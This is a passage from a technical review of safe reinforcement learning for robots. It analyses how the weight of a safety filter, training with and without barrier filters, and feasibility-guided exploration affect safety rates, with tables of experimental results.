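| Maximum weight | Cart: safe from feasible starts | Car-Circle: safe | Car-Circle: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.01% | 95.31% | 19.0 |
| Half | 99.99% | 99.48% | 18.5 |
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 19.2 |
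| Double | 100% | 100% | 17.9 |

A one-dimensional example explains how safety can collapse so suddenly. Suppose that the policy proposes ũ, that only actions up to u_s are safe, and that above u_s the predicted violation rises with slope s. The filter's loss is lowest at

u = max{ u_s, ũ − ws/2 }.

The filter is therefore exactly safe once w reaches 2(ũ − u_s)/s, and below that weight it corrects too little. For a cart moving right at v = 0.5 with a time step of 0.1, s is about 0.05, so turning full acceleration into full braking requires a weight of 80. At half that weight, the cart coasts over the edge. Halving the time step halves s and doubles the weight needed.

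The task policy probably makes the failure worse. The cart's reward keeps rising beyond the limit, so once the filter is too weak, PPO trains the policy to get past the filter. At a quarter of the weight, the cart's return was higher than the safe optimum.

This penalty problem still looks easier than the original one. The filter's loss balances safety against the size of a correction, which is known exactly and has a fixed upper bound, whereas an ordinary penalty is balanced against a return that the learner must estimate and that changes as the policy improves. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the filter's loss. A finite weight can also be exact in each state, as long as Q rises with a definite slope beyond the safe actions, so the filter doesn't need a separate multiplier for every state.

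Setting w too high also does little harm, because w doesn't multiply anything in the task policy's gradient. Doubling the maximum lowered the return by 0.4% on the cart and 7% on Car-Circle. The designer still has to find a large enough value, but doesn't need to adjust it in response to violations, so there is no feedback loop to oscillate.

A large w cannot correct an error in the critic. Discounting makes some infeasible states look feasible, and even a perfect minimiser of the filter's loss would then accept actions that lead to a violation. The margin δ can offset part of this error but lowers the return somewhat. Zhang and colleagues say FAITH has no formal guarantee because of discounting, finite weights and learning errors. The critic also depends on its data, and without the backup actor's runs in memory, the cart's safety rate averaged 84% and varied widely between seeds.

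### Training with a filter and removing it

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier filter mainly to train the policy. The filter limits a robot's speed towards an obstacle to α times the distance, so at 0.5 m and α = 1 it allows up to 0.5 m/s. During training, the filter corrects unsafe actions, and each correction lowers the reward. The deployed robot runs without the filter, so it does not rely on noisy position estimates to correct its actions.

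They compared the combinations on a task where a point robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives the success rate over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | With filter when deployed | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. Training had not discouraged it from proposing unsafe actions, because the filter always caught them, as with Yun and colleagues' quadrotor. A policy trained on the filtered reward alone, like FAITH's, will probably always need its filter.

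The safety reward accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. Adding the filter during training raised that success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. With random disturbances during training, the gain was larger, from 87.6% to 91.7%. The filter more clearly helped by preventing violations during training and speeding up learning. But this approach puts the safety term and its weight back in the task policy's objective.

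Yang and colleagues also trained a G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it on real obstacle courses and stairs without a filter. The robot climbed steps 0.3 m high, but caught its feet on them when it used a policy trained without the barrier. These trials, too, were demonstrations and did not measure a failure rate.

### When nobody knows which starts are feasible

Failed runs don't show which starting conditions are infeasible, so it is unclear which ones are worth training on. Feasibility-guided exploration, from So and colleagues, addresses this by learning a policy and an estimate of the feasible starting conditions together.

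The algorithm keeps a list of every start from which some policy has stayed safe. It trains a classifier on a mixture of these starts, all labelled feasible, and fresh runs labelled by whether the current policy stayed safe. Let a be the share of the mixture that comes from the list. If a start is equally common in both sources and the current policy stays safe from it with probability q, the classifier's ideal output is

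a + (1 − a)q.

With a = 0.9, a start on the list scores at least 0.9 even if the current policy always fails there. An infeasible start can never join the list and always fails, so its ideal score is 0. A threshold between 0 and 0.9 prevents the algorithm from accepting infeasible starts or discarding starts that an earlier policy solved but the current one does not. Feasible starts that no policy has solved yet also look infeasible.

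The algorithm therefore changes which starts it trains on. It samples some from those not yet solved, to add to the list of solved starts, and others from solved starts where the current policy does badly, so that the policy doesn't lose the ability to solve them. The rest come from the original distribution. In a set of simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies covered over 50% more of the difficult starts than those of the best existing method.

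This method trains only for safety, with no task reward, so it would suit training a backup policy better than training a complete controller. It also assumes deterministic dynamics. If the next state is random, the method can add a starting state to the list after one lucky run and keep it there, even though most runs from that state fail.
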